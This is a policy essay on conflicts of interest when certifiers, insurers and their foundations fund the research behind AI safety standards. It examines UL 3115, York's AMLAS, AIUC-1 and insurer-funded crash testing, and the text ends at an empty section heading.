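# Conflicts of interest when certification businesses fund the science of AI safety

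## What assurance is, who pays for it, and how a conflict of interest arises

Assurance means checking a product, system or organisation and reporting the result so that others can rely on it. Assurance providers sell these checks, and include testing laboratories, certifiers, auditors and rating firms. They have long checked electrical goods, food and company accounts, and a newer group checks artificial intelligence. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which it valued at about £1.01 billion in 2024. According to the roadmap, technical standards for AI are still developing, so it is unclear what requirements AI systems, or the firms that check them, should meet.

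Part of the money for the research needed to fill this gap comes from assurance providers, their owners, or foundations funded by their profits. The results can end up in the standards against which the same providers later sell certificates. The options are to let them pay, to replace their money with public or pooled money, or to accept it under strict rules. Choosing among these options requires distinguishing two conflicts of interest that people easily confuse.

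### Standards, tests, certificates and accreditation

A standard for an electric coffee pot is a written set of requirements and test methods, such as how hot the handle may become and how to measure it. A laboratory that follows the methods produces data about the pot but does not judge whether it meets the standard. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that the maker may then declare on its own authority that the pot meets the standard. If a body independent of both maker and user makes the statement, it is a certification. Accreditation is another body's approval of the certifier or laboratory, based on a check of its competence and impartiality.

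In Carnahan and Phelps's coffee pot example, the standard is meant to ensure electrical safety, but it covers the cord and leaves out the heating element. A pot with a dangerous element can then receive a valid certificate even if the laboratory measures accurately, the certifier reports honestly and the accreditor does its job.

Standards should be based on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience", according to a note attached to the international definition of a standard that Carnahan and Phelps reproduce. Whoever pays for the science therefore has some influence over the standard, even without a seat on the committee that writes it.

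### Who can pay for a check

The people who drink the coffee could pay for the testing. A consumer organisation can buy pots in a shop, test them and sell the findings to its subscribers, and a large purchaser can test pots before it orders. The payer then wants the truth about the pot. But findings also reach buyers who didn't pay for them, so each buyer does best if another buyer pays.

The state could pay out of taxes, and government inspectors already examine some goods, such as meat in the United States. An insurer could pay, because it will have to compensate the owner if the pot starts a kitchen fire. Or the maker could pay, because a certificate helps to sell the pot. This last arrangement is familiar in certification and in credit rating, where the borrower usually pays to have its own bond rated.

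Certifiers acknowledge the difficulty openly. ACCREDIA (2019), the Italian accreditation body, treats it as well known that a certifier's clients provide its income and are a potential threat to its impartiality. It singles out certifiers with few clients, which depend on keeping every one. The international rulebook for bodies that certify management systems, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2015), defines impartiality as objectivity, meaning that conflicts of interest either do not exist or have been resolved so that they do no harm. A certifier paid by its clients cannot claim to have no conflicts, so it can meet this definition only by resolving them.

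### A feature of the situation

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson, in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (2009), defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that people reasonably believe create a substantial risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. This differs from ordinary speech, where "you have a conflict of interest" sounds like an accusation. The primary interest is the purpose of the activity, such as a correct verdict for a certifier or a true and useful finding for a researcher. The secondary interest is typically money, but it may also be promotion, recognition or a favour to a friend. Secondary interests are objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to count than the other secondary interests, though Thompson does not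 think it is more corrupting.

The conflict therefore exists whether or not anyone gives in to it. A certifier that has taken makers' fees for thirty years has had a conflict of interest throughout, even if it has never changed a verdict to please them. Changing one would be a separate wrong, perhaps negligence or bribery. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which draws on Thompson's work, likewise treats a finding of conflict of interest as a description of someone's position, not a judgment of their character.

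People who are told they have a conflict of interest commonly give one of two replies, and neither works very well. Some say "I would never let money sway me", which may be true, but nobody has accused them of being swayed. Others say "judge my results and leave my funding out of it". Thompson answers that most people who depend on a result cannot judge it, and that those who can may do so only after the damage is done.

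The concept of a conflict of interest can also be applied too broadly. Fung and Thompson warn that rules can miss cases that need regulating and catch cases that are harmless. The Ash Center's summary of their work, *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest*, mentions an education economist whom the rules kept away from federal student loan policy because she, like tens of millions of other Americans, had a student loan.

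The useful question is usually how severe a conflict is. Thompson would judge severity by the size of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, the room for discretion, the harm that could result and the independence of whoever reviews the work. Discretion matters a good deal here because conventional methods leave little room for improper influence, and there are few conventional methods for measuring AI safety so far.

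### The client's money and the provider's money

In the client-pays conflict, the maker of a coffee pot pays the certifier for a verdict on it. In provider-funded research, the certifier, its owner or a foundation it funds pays scientists to work out how coffee pots should be tested. A client's payment could sway one verdict at a time, but research funding could sway the test method, and any flaw in the method would affect every later verdict based on it.

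That is also why the conflict in provider-funded research is the harder of the two to detect. If a certifier passes a bad pot to please a client, a second laboratory can repeat the test and get a different answer. If the test itself is weak, other laboratories will get the same answer, even those that funded no research and have no stake in the method. Comparing certifiers, which is a natural way to catch a lenient one, therefore does not reveal the weakness. The payment may also have gone to a university years earlier, and no certificate mentions it. Peer review is not much of a safeguard either, because, as Thompson observes, it checks the results of particular projects better than the direction of research as a whole.

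A drug company that pays for drug research wants the drug to look good. An assurance provider does not sell the coffee pot it tests and may not care whether the pot passes, but it does want a test that customers will buy. That test might be cheap and lenient, but it might equally be an elaborate one that competitors lack the equipment to run, so the direction of any bias depends on the market.

### How a provider's money can reach the yardstick

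Money can affect at least six things: which questions researchers ask, how they design a study, what reaches readers, which test enters the standard, which rivals lose their place, and whose career depends on the next grant. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, food, tobacco and alcohol, where the sponsor sold the product under study. It establishes that these effects occur, but it is a much weaker guide to how often they occur among assurance providers.

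Heiss and Freiling (2026) note in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* that influence often begins with the choice of questions, through targeted calls for proposals. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, a review, reports that 40% of research projects sponsored by the food industry dealt with lack of physical activity as a cause of ill health, while 10% dealt with highly processed food. Each project may have been excellent, but the selection of topics was skewed. The equivalent for coffee pots would be many good papers about cords and very few about heating elements. Registering hypotheses in advance, a common safeguard against bias, does not correct this skew, because it does not change which questions researchers study.

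Sponsors have more room to influence a study's design. The same review describes a 2006 overview of clinical trials, in which most of the industry-funded ones compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, with another drug from the same company, or with a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be rigorous without showing whether a competitor's drug works better. A provider could similarly pay for studies that compare its test with no test. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues more generally that studies with high internal validity can still favour the sponsor through the framing of the question, the actual conduct of the work, and incomplete reporting.

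A sponsor can mislead readers by holding back its own unwelcome results, or by selectively sharing genuine results from other scientists. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model in which scientists compare an old treatment, which works half the time, with a new one that is slightly better. The scientists run trials, share the data and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policy makers start out sceptical of the new treatment and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist also sends them genuine results from honest scientists, but only those that by chance favour the old treatment. Under many settings, the scientists concluded that the new treatment was better while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was not. Policy makers who listened to more scientists were harder to mislead.

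The model probably makes this look easier than it is. Its policy makers can receive the same favourable result twice, once from a scientist and once from the propagandist, and they don't account for the propagandist's selection of results. A standards committee could do better if it knew who had compiled its reading list, which is a reason to disclose that information.

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) reconstructs a real case in which the remaining routes appear together. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to judge drugs against irregular heartbeat. A group around the Harvard professor Bernard Lown counted deaths, which was expensive and took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether the drug suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look effective. Manufacturers funded researchers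 who used the quick measure. They also convened a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate such drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker called counting cardiac deaths "unreasonably expensive". Researchers with other views attended, but none of them presented. When Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts.

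The quick measure gradually became the default, even for researchers without industry money. A large randomised trial then showed that the drugs raised the risk of death. Holman and Bruner cite one estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, if not hundreds of thousands. Yet Morganroth had held the same views before the companies came to him, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner conclude that the companies did not need to corrupt anyone, because they found people who already believed in the convenient method and made them productive.

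Productivity matters because more productive researchers are more likely to train the next generation. In Holman and Bruner's model of such a field, the probability that a newcomer adopts an established researcher's methods equals that researcher's share of all the trials established researchers run. If nineteen researchers run 75 trials each, each has a 1 in 19 chance, or about 5%, of passing on their methods. If a sponsor pays for another 100 trials by one of them, that researcher's chance rises to 175 in 1,525, or about 11%. Over many retirements, the sponsor's preferred method spreads. The effect disappears if all researchers start with the same method, because the sponsor then has nothing to select.

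Careers can tie people to a funder more directly. *The 'snowball effect'* (Mitchell and McCambridge, 2021) reports interviews with seven researchers who had taken money from the alcohol industry early in their careers. The grants were small, and the researchers reported no interference with the funded work. But the first grant led to others, and five of the seven went on to advise industry bodies, some of them on the committees that decided who would get the next round of grants. Seven interviews cannot show how common this is, but they do show that a grant with no strings attached can grow into a relationship that has them.

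### Two tests: an invented example

Suppose a certifier can offer two safety tests for coffee pots. The figures are invented, and income is what remains after the cost of testing.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pots caught, out of 100 | 60 | 90 |
| Income per sale | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Sales | 500 | 80 |
| Total income | $2.5 million | $1.6 million |

Test B misses 10 of every 100 dangerous pots and test A misses 40, but A brings in $900,000 more. B would need 125 sales to bring in as much as A.

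The certifier gives a university a grant to study test A. The scientists are competent and free to publish what they find. They correctly report that A catches 60 of every 100 dangerous pots, that different laboratories get the same result, and that a small manufacturer can afford it. Nobody funds comparable work on B, which has only one small study with an uncertain result. The committee writing the standard has a dozen solid papers on A, so it reasonably chooses A. From then on, this certifier and all its competitors certify 40 of every 100 dangerous pots they test. An investigator would find no false statement in any of this, but nobody had established that a test could catch 90 of every 100.

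The certifier can reasonably argue that the cheap test, A, does more good because more makers buy it. Suppose that one pot in ten is dangerous and that certification is voluntary. With 500 sales, Test A would be used on 50 dangerous pots and stop 30. With 80 sales, Test B would be used on 8 and stop about 7. But if the law required all 500 makers to pass whichever test the standard named, B would do more good, stopping 45 dangerous pots compared with A's 30. The certifier's financial interest would also switch to B, since 500 sales of it would bring in $10 million. Which test belongs in the standard therefore depends on facts about both tests and on whether certification is compulsory. The committee can weigh these only if somebody has studied B as carefully as A, but as long as certification is voluntary, the certifier has a financial reason to pay only for studies of A.

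## How certification money reaches AI safety research

In the coffee pot example, the certifier paid a university directly to study the certifier's own test. Most AI assurance providers have looser ties to research. A charity may own the certifier and sell some of its shares in it to pay for science, or a new company may write the standard itself with help from academics.

Public filings and announcements document three such arrangements: the UL group in the United States, Lloyd's Register Foundation and the University of York in Britain, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents. These records show payments and, in one case, a citation in a draft standard. None of them shows a funder distorting a finding, but company accounts and press releases are unlikely to reveal that.

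### The three UL organisations

UL was founded in 1894 and now consists of three organisations. UL Solutions, which is listed on the New York Stock Exchange, had revenue of about $3.1 billion in 2025. The other two, UL Standards & Engagement and UL Research Institutes, are non-profits. According to UL Research Institutes' *UL Enterprise Launches New Brands* (2022), the institutes study risks to human safety, the standards body turns research into safety standards, and UL Solutions sells testing, inspection, certification, software and advice.

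UL Research Institutes is at the top of the ownership chain. It is the sole member of UL Standards & Engagement, a position much like that of a parent company, and UL Standards & Engagement controls UL Solutions. According to UL Solutions' *Annual Report 2025*, the standards body held 61.6% of the company's shares at the end of 2025 and 94.1% of the votes, because each of its shares carries ten votes. UL Solutions needs the standards body's written consent for a very large acquisition, a new chief executive or a change in dividend policy. Four of the company's directors were also trustees of UL Research Institutes. One chaired the institutes' board, and another chaired the board of the standards body.

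UL Standards & Engagement has raised money by selling part of its stake. The audited accounts in Underwriters Laboratories' *Reports on Federal Awards in Accordance with the Uniform Guidance* give enough detail about three public offerings to calculate the proceeds before costs. Underwriters Laboratories is the legal name of UL Research Institutes.

| Offering | Shares sold | Price per share | Proceeds before costs |
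|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 38.9 million | $28 | $1.09 billion |
| September 2024 | 23.0 million | $49 | $1.13 billion |
| December 2025 | 14.4 million | $78 | $1.12 billion |

After costs, the three sales brought in about $3.2 billion. UL Solutions had also paid UL Standards & Engagement a special dividend of $600 million in December 2023, partly with borrowed money. After the first offering, UL Standards & Engagement announced that it had received $1.03 billion and intended to spend all of it on its charitable mission, including standards, public advocacy and support for the institutes' research. It did not say how much would go to each of these.

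The institutes spent $87 million on research in 2025, up from $64 million in 2024. The federal government contributed about $1.5 million in 2025, so the institutes rely very little on public grants. Their accounts cover research on fire, batteries, chemicals and health, but include no separate figure for AI, which may well be a small share of the total.

Selling shares has made the non-profits somewhat less dependent on the certifier. The group held investments of about $6.6 billion at the end of 2025, enough to cover about thirty years of the non-profits' spending at that year's rate. But UL Standards & Engagement also kept about 124 million shares in UL Solutions, worth roughly $9.7 billion at the December 2025 price. A 10% fall in that price would have cost it more than ten times what the institutes spend on research in a year.

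UL Solutions warns its investors about the same conflict as a risk to its own business. It says the institutes could publish research with bad implications for its customers' products, or the standards body could adopt standards that force customers to redesign them, and customers might then react in ways that hurt the company. It also lists the institutes' research as a possible source of disputes with its owners.

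This warning is some evidence that the non-profits are free to publish unwelcome results. It also implies that they would lose money by doing so, through the shares they own. I would not put much weight on it either way, because companies include such warnings largely to protect themselves against lawsuits, and this one includes no example of a study or standard that lost UL Solutions a customer.

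In the same report, UL Solutions lists two risks to its business: any reduction in required inspections, tests or certifications, and any rule that would make it accept other firms' test results. A standard that needs less testing might please its customers, but it would reduce the company's revenue.

### UL's money in AI research

In 2022 Underwriters Laboratories (UL) committed $7 million over three years to the new Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI) at Northwestern University. According to Campus Technology's *Research Hub to Explore Safety and Equity in AI*, UL's digital safety institute was to lead the centre's research and operations jointly with the university. CASMI set out to refine a framework for evaluating the effects of AI systems. Christopher Cramer, then UL's chief research officer, spoke of developing tests and holding machine learning to standards.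 For the second and third years, the partners planned to look for ways to connect the researchers with industry.

Joint leadership can help this kind of research because UL has long experience of turning findings into tests, which a computer science department usually lacks. But joint leadership also gives the funder a say in which questions the centre studies, and Heiss and Freiling found that influence often begins with the choice of questions.

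CASMI and UL's Digital Safety Research Institute then use part of the money to sponsor eight projects at seven institutions, according to UL Research Institutes' *Digital Safety Research Institute Partnering to Fund New Research*. The Digital Safety Research Institute also does its own research. According to UL Research Institutes' *Truly Open Large Language Model Safety Partnership Launches*, it planned to work with the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, on red-teaming (deliberately trying to elicit unsafe behaviour from) the laboratory's OLMo language models. The stated aim was to move towards safety practices based on independent assessment before a product's release.

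More independent assessment would also mean more work for companies like UL Solutions. Many people with nothing to sell want it too, so the aim is not evidence of a commercial motive. But a funder affiliated with a certification business could still choose partners who already favour outside assessment, which is the kind of selection Holman and Bruner found in research on heart drugs.

UL Research Institutes also runs an open competition, *Discoveries in Safety Grants*, which seems to have funded little AI safety research so far. It offers up to $200,000 a year for up to three years. The institutes choose the topics, and their own researchers decide which applicants may submit a full proposal. External reviewers join them only to assess the full proposals. Digital safety is an eligible field, but the four topics for 2026 concern wildfires and the recycling of energy storage devices, and none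 of the ten awards listed for 2023–24 is about AI safety.

### UL 3115

UL Solutions certifies products that contain AI against its own criteria, UL 3115, which cover matters such as robustness, transparency, data handling and human oversight. UL Solutions (2025) calls UL 3115 an "outline of investigation", its term for criteria it develops for new technologies that have no established UL Standard. The company published UL 3115 on 31 October 2025 and announced the certification service three days later.

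The practical case for this approach is that companies are already selling products with AI in them, and buyers want some kind of check now. In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), chief scientist Robert Slone points out that an outline is quick to update, which matters in a field that changes fast. The drawback is that nobody outside the company has to agree to the contents. The launch announcement refers to international standards that UL 3115 draws on, but it mentions no outside committee, vote or public consultation. It also mentions no research by CASMI or UL Research Institutes, so any link between the $7 million and the certification criteria remains undocumented.

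The criteria may not stay private for long. Slone said something like UL 3115 may eventually become a UL Standard. AI CERTs' *UL 3115*, a page from a company that sells AI training, reports that the American and Canadian standards bodies have already listed joint work on a consensus standard. A committee could then change any of the criteria, but it would probably start from a text written by a company that was already selling certificates based on it.

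UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates on 12 March 2026. One went to Qcells for software that manages energy in data centres, and the other to Omniconn for a system that runs smart buildings. The company said that its assessments had confirmed the robustness, reliability, transparency and accountability of both systems. In an interview two months later, Slone said that UL Solutions was delivering the service "entirely through document review", with no physical testing. Customers submit documents that show how they built their systems. Slone also said that "we test how a system responds under different conditions", which is hard to reconcile with document review unless the customer runs the tests and sends in the results.

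Reviewing documents can be a sensible way to check whether a company has assigned responsibility for a system or planned for its updates, but it is a weaker way to find out what the system does when something unexpected happens. A buyer who knows the UL mark from electrical goods might reasonably assume that someone in a laboratory had tried to make the product fail. Slone added that certification applies to a particular version and use, and does not mean that a product is free of risk.

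The Digital Safety Research Institute studies hands-on testing of AI models, so it is well placed to measure how much document review misses. A study comparing the two methods would be a good test of the institutes' independence, because a finding that document review missed most of the dangerous faults could embarrass the group's own certification business.

UL Solutions also sells help to the companies it may certify. Its *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* presents training, advice, assessment under UL 3115 and verification of marketing claims as one range. This is mainly a client-pays conflict, because a certifier that has advised a customer on its AI may be reluctant to fail that AI. The company recognises the problem in medical devices, where a notice on its website rules out consultancy for customers whose devices it assesses under certain European, British and international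 schemes. The launch announcement for UL 3115 has no such rule for AI, although the notice mentions general processes for managing conflicts of interest.

### Lloyd's Register Foundation and the University of York

Lloyd's Register Foundation is a British charity that owns Lloyd's Register, a company best known for inspecting and certifying ships. In 2016 the Foundation published a review of robotics and autonomous systems, which identified assurance and regulation as a big obstacle to benefiting from the technology. The Foundation and the University of York then jointly funded research on that obstacle.

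The first programme ran from 2018 to 2023 and cost £12 million, which the Foundation and the university shared, according to the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*. It funded 26 demonstration projects worldwide, published 169 peer-reviewed papers, trained more than 1,000 people, and contributed to 14 research, regulatory and standards publications.

Its successor is the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, also at York. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* describes the centre as a £10 million partnership, but lists a grant of £13.9 million running from 2017 to 2028. The Foundation does not explain the difference. It may be contributing £13.9 million towards the £22 million cost of both programmes, with York covering the rest.

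A draft standard refers to work funded by the York money. The first programme produced AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a machine-learning component is safe enough for its intended use. Lloyd's Register Foundation reports that the British Standards Institution's draft of BS 30440, a framework for validating AI in healthcare, refers to AMLAS. The draft also links to a white paper on human factors that grew out of one of the demonstration projects. Experts from the York centre also contributed to the draft.

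All of this happened openly. The Foundation describes work with regulators and standards bodies as a strategic priority, and research on assurance is of little use unless it reaches the people who write standards. Committees also normally consult the experts whose methods they cite, particularly in a field with few experts.

The commercial link is weaker here than at UL. Healthcare software has little to do with ships, and anyone can use the York centre's guidance for free, including competitors of Lloyd's Register. But the centre also works on maritime systems, and a method for assuring autonomous ships would be much closer to what the Foundation's company sells.

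It matters whether the committee had equally good research on an alternative to AMLAS, but the citation alone does not show whether it did. Nothing in the record suggests that the Foundation asked York to change a result or favour a method that suited Lloyd's Register.

### AIUC-1

AIUC combines several jobs that separate organisations usually do. It wrote AIUC-1, a standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. It issues the certificates and sells insurance for AI agents. It also accredits the audit firms that check customers against the standard. Sensiba, one such firm, announced its provisional accreditation with an endorsement from AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani.

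*AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that AIUC has raised $40 million. This is investment in the business, not a research budget. AIUC's link with academic research is in its account of how its standard, AIUC-1, was developed. An announcement by Fieldguide (2026), a company that makes AI software for auditors, includes AIUC's statement that it developed the standard with Stanford, MIT, the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. A similar description published by Schellman, an audit firm that works with AIUC, names Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE but neither university.

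"Developed with Stanford" could describe a funded research project, a professor's paid consultancy or a few hours of unpaid comments on a draft. Neither description of the standard mentions a payment to a university or outside researcher, or identifies a study on which the standard relies. There is therefore no documented funding from AIUC for academic research. The universities' names still help to sell the standard, but a buyer would need to know who contributed, what they did and on what terms before giving those names much weight.

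Schellman's description also mentions a consortium of more than 60 security leaders from large companies. They are a useful counterweight because companies that buy AI agents have good reason to want a test that finds faults. But buyers can also become certification clients. KPMG (2026), one of the four largest accounting firms, announced in August 2026 that its interviewing agent, aIQ Capture, had earned an AIUC-1 certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance also has two roles. It helped develop the standard, and it says it now lists AIUC-1 certificates in its public registry.

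AIUC-1 appears to involve much more testing than UL 3115. KPMG's agent went through more than 900 technical tests, including attempts to make it produce false information or follow malicious instructions hidden in its input. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* describes thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, with further tests at least every quarter. Outsiders would need data on later failures to judge whether these are the right tests, however many there are. Still, AIUC combines more roles in one company than UL does, yet its certificate seems to rest on more direct evidence of how a product behaves, so a certifier's structure alone is not enough to judge the quality of its tests. Insurance may give AIUC a reason to be strict, depending on who bears the losses.

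CFO Dive quotes Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG as saying that the certification is "evidence of rigor" but does not eliminate risk.

In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which could make AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, much more common. The AICPA governs SOC 2, a widely used type of report on how a service company controls its systems and data. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

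An auditor can be independent of the company it audits and still use a standard whose owner earns money when more companies seek certificates. The partnership also shows that a private standard can spread without going through a public standards committee. If enough accountants offer AIUC-1 and enough customers ask for it, companies will have to treat it as a requirement, regardless of the research behind it.

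### Who sits on the European committee

The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems. A company that follows an officially recognised "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards for this purpose.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the technology industry dominates this work. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, reports that of the 143 committee members the Observatory identified, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. In questions to the European Commission, the Observatory put academia at 16% and civil society at 9%.

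These figures mostly concern a different conflict from the one at UL or York. An AI developer on the committee helps write rules for its own products, while an assurance provider helps write the test it will sell. The published categories do not separate developers from assurance providers. Some of the 24 consultancies may earn money by helping clients comply with the standards, and some of the 54 companies may sell certification, but the totals do not show how many. They also leave out who paid for members' research, so an academic whose centre depends on a certifier's foundation would count towards the 16%.

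A count of members is also an imperfect measure of influence. A few well-prepared people can write most of a technical document while others attend an occasional meeting, so 55% of the members could write much more or much less than 55% of the text. However, large companies can afford more staff time for this work than a charity or a university department can. UL Solutions, for example, reports that it is active in more than 1,200 standards panels and technical committees worldwide.

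The European Commission (2025) replied to the Observatory that inclusiveness was a priority and that several EU officials were following the committee's work, a closer involvement than usual. The Observatory later complained to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, about how the Commission oversees the standards work. The Ombudsman raised the complaint in a letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Commission has since formally replied.

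## The case for science paid for by certifiers and insurers

UL Research Institutes relies very little on public grants, so if the certification money disappeared, someone else would have to replace it. Defenders of provider-funded research can begin their case with this point, because few others have much reason to pay for the work.

Safety measurement is what economists call a public good. As with the coffee pot tests, people who paid nothing can use the results, so most of them wait for others to pay. Charity fills part of the gap, sometimes together with other funders. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) lists AIUC among the funders of Miles Brundage's new institute for AI auditing, alongside charitable funders and individual donors.

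Companies that test or insure products are better placed than most to fund safety research. A testing laboratory sees products fail before they go on sale, and an insurer sees claims from those that fail afterwards, so both can learn which hazards the existing tests miss. Both also lose when a test is wrong. A few fatal accidents with certified products could destroy buyers' trust in the certifier's mark, which its business depends on, and an insurer has to pay the claims. The insurer's motive is probably more reliable, because claims arrive even if nobody traces an accident to a bad test, while a certifier's reputation suffers only if people notice the connection.

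AIUC's founders, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, make the insurer's case with the policy researcher Cristian Trout in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. They write that "accurately quantifying and carefully managing risk is how insurers profit from it", and they argue that self-interest therefore leads insurers to develop standards, run audits and fund safety research.

One difficulty is that an insurer's research also helps its rivals. Suppose a study costs $10 million and saves the industry $50 million in claims. An insurer with a tenth of the market would save only $5 million, so it would not pay for the study alone. If all insurers share the cost by market size, the same insurer pays $1 million and still saves $5 million. American fire and car insurers have both jointly funded safety work, and their record is the main evidence for this view.

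### Fire insurers and electricity

In 1894 fire insurers backed a new laboratory, the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which later became Underwriters Laboratories. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, explains that the insurers needed honest assessments of electricity because their own capital was at stake when buildings burned. Weil says the laboratory earned its authority in the decades when it answered to the insurers.

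Fire insurers also founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. The association still drafts model fire codes, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. State and local governments almost always adopt such codes, partly because insurers grade how rigorously each community enforces them and set premiums accordingly. Insurers' money thus went to both the testing and the rules. That arrangement worries critics of provider-funded research, but the insurers paying for this work wanted fewer fires.

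It is much less clear how many fires the laboratory prevented. Weil notes that UL's mark is on billions of products, and Kvist has called it a broadly very successful standard. But neither gives figures for electrical fires before and after the mark appeared, or describes any early test and its results. The mark's spread is good evidence that manufacturers and buyers valued it, but only indirect evidence that it prevented fires, since fire codes were changing in the same period.

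### Car insurers and the small-overlap crash test

The record is far better for cars. American car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959, nine years before the first federal vehicle safety standards took effect. Nearly every state requires car owners to carry liability insurance, so insurers pay for much of the harm that cars do. Trout and colleagues credit the institute with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Its crash-test ratings began only in 1995, so they can have contributed little to that fall.

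The first of these tests drove a car into a barrier at 40 miles per hour, with 40% of the car's width hitting it. IIHS rated the results good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Eventually almost every new car earned a good rating, yet people were still dying in frontal crashes. IIHS investigated and found that about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of good-rated cars involved only a front corner of the car. In these crashes, a tree or pole often misses the main beams meant to absorb the impact, so the passenger compartment takes most of the force.

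In 2012 IIHS therefore introduced the small-overlap test. The speed is the same, but only 25% of the car's front hits a rigid barrier five feet tall, on the driver's side. A belted dummy the size of an average man sits in the driver's seat. Engineers measure how far the structure pushes into the passenger compartment, read the dummy's sensors, and judge how well the belt and airbags controlled its movement.

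Claims Journal (2012) published the first results, for 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars. The Acura TL and Volvo S60 earned good ratings and the Infiniti G an acceptable one. Four were rated marginal, and the Mercedes-Benz C-Class, Audi A4 and two Lexus models were rated poor. Of all the vehicles tested early in the programme, about 10% were rated good and 40% poor.

Car makers responded quickly. By mid-2016, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. But some makers had strengthened only the driver's side, the side that IIHS tested. When IIHS crashed seven small SUVs on the passenger side, all with good driver-side ratings, only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good rating. The Toyota RAV4 would have rated poor because its structure intruded 13 inches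 further than on the driver's side and its door opened.

IIHS was partly responsible, since it had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that meant improving more vehicles sooner. It published the embarrassing result anyway and added a passenger-side test in 2017. By 2023 virtually every vehicle it tested earned a good rating on both sides. The episode is perhaps the best evidence for this view, because a body funded by insurers twice looked for deaths that its own tests had missed. It also shows how much depends on what a test covers, since carmakers may improve only what it measures.

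### What the test did for deaths

IIHS staff have estimated the effect on deaths in two studies. The first, summarised in IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), compared driver deaths per police-reported frontal crash from 2012 to 2020. After adjusting for vehicle type, weight and driver demographics, the researchers found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11% for acceptable vehicles and a statistically non-significant 5% for marginal ones. Federal databases do not identify small-overlap crashes, so the study included all frontal crashes. The benefit in small-overlap crashes is probably larger.

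Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, then estimated how many more people would have died if the share of good-rated vehicles had stayed where it was at the start of each test. Their formula for each year is:

Lives saved = D × E × (G − G₀) ÷ (1 − E × G)

D is the number of deaths that year, E is the proportion by which a good rating lowers the death rate, G is the share of rated vehicles with a good rating that year, and G₀ is the share at the start. The division is needed because D already reflects the safer cars on the road. With invented figures of 1,000 deaths, a 20% benefit and a rise in good ratings from 10% to 60%, the formula gives 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.88, or about 114 lives.

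Schumacher and colleagues estimated that the driver-side small-overlap test had saved 3,592 lives by the end of 2024. They estimated that five crash tests together had saved 48,352 lives since 1999, worth $538 billion by the US government's method of valuing a life. Member insurers had given IIHS and its data affiliate $600 million in total.

These figures probably overstate the benefit of the small-overlap test. The calculation assumes a benefit of 20% for people wearing seat belts and 25% for those without, and it does not adjust for driver age or vehicle weight as the earlier study did. Using 12% instead would reduce the estimate to a little under 2,000 lives. The method also credits IIHS with every increase in good ratings, although some improvements might have happened anyway. The US road safety agency credits no lives to IIHS tests in its count of lives saved by vehicle technology,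 because it had already counted under other headings the improvements made at the same time.

Both studies are provider-funded research in which an institute assesses its own programme. But even if the true benefit of the five tests were a tenth of the estimate, it would be about 90 times what the insurers paid, so the ratings would still have been worth the money.

### The AIUC founders' version for AI

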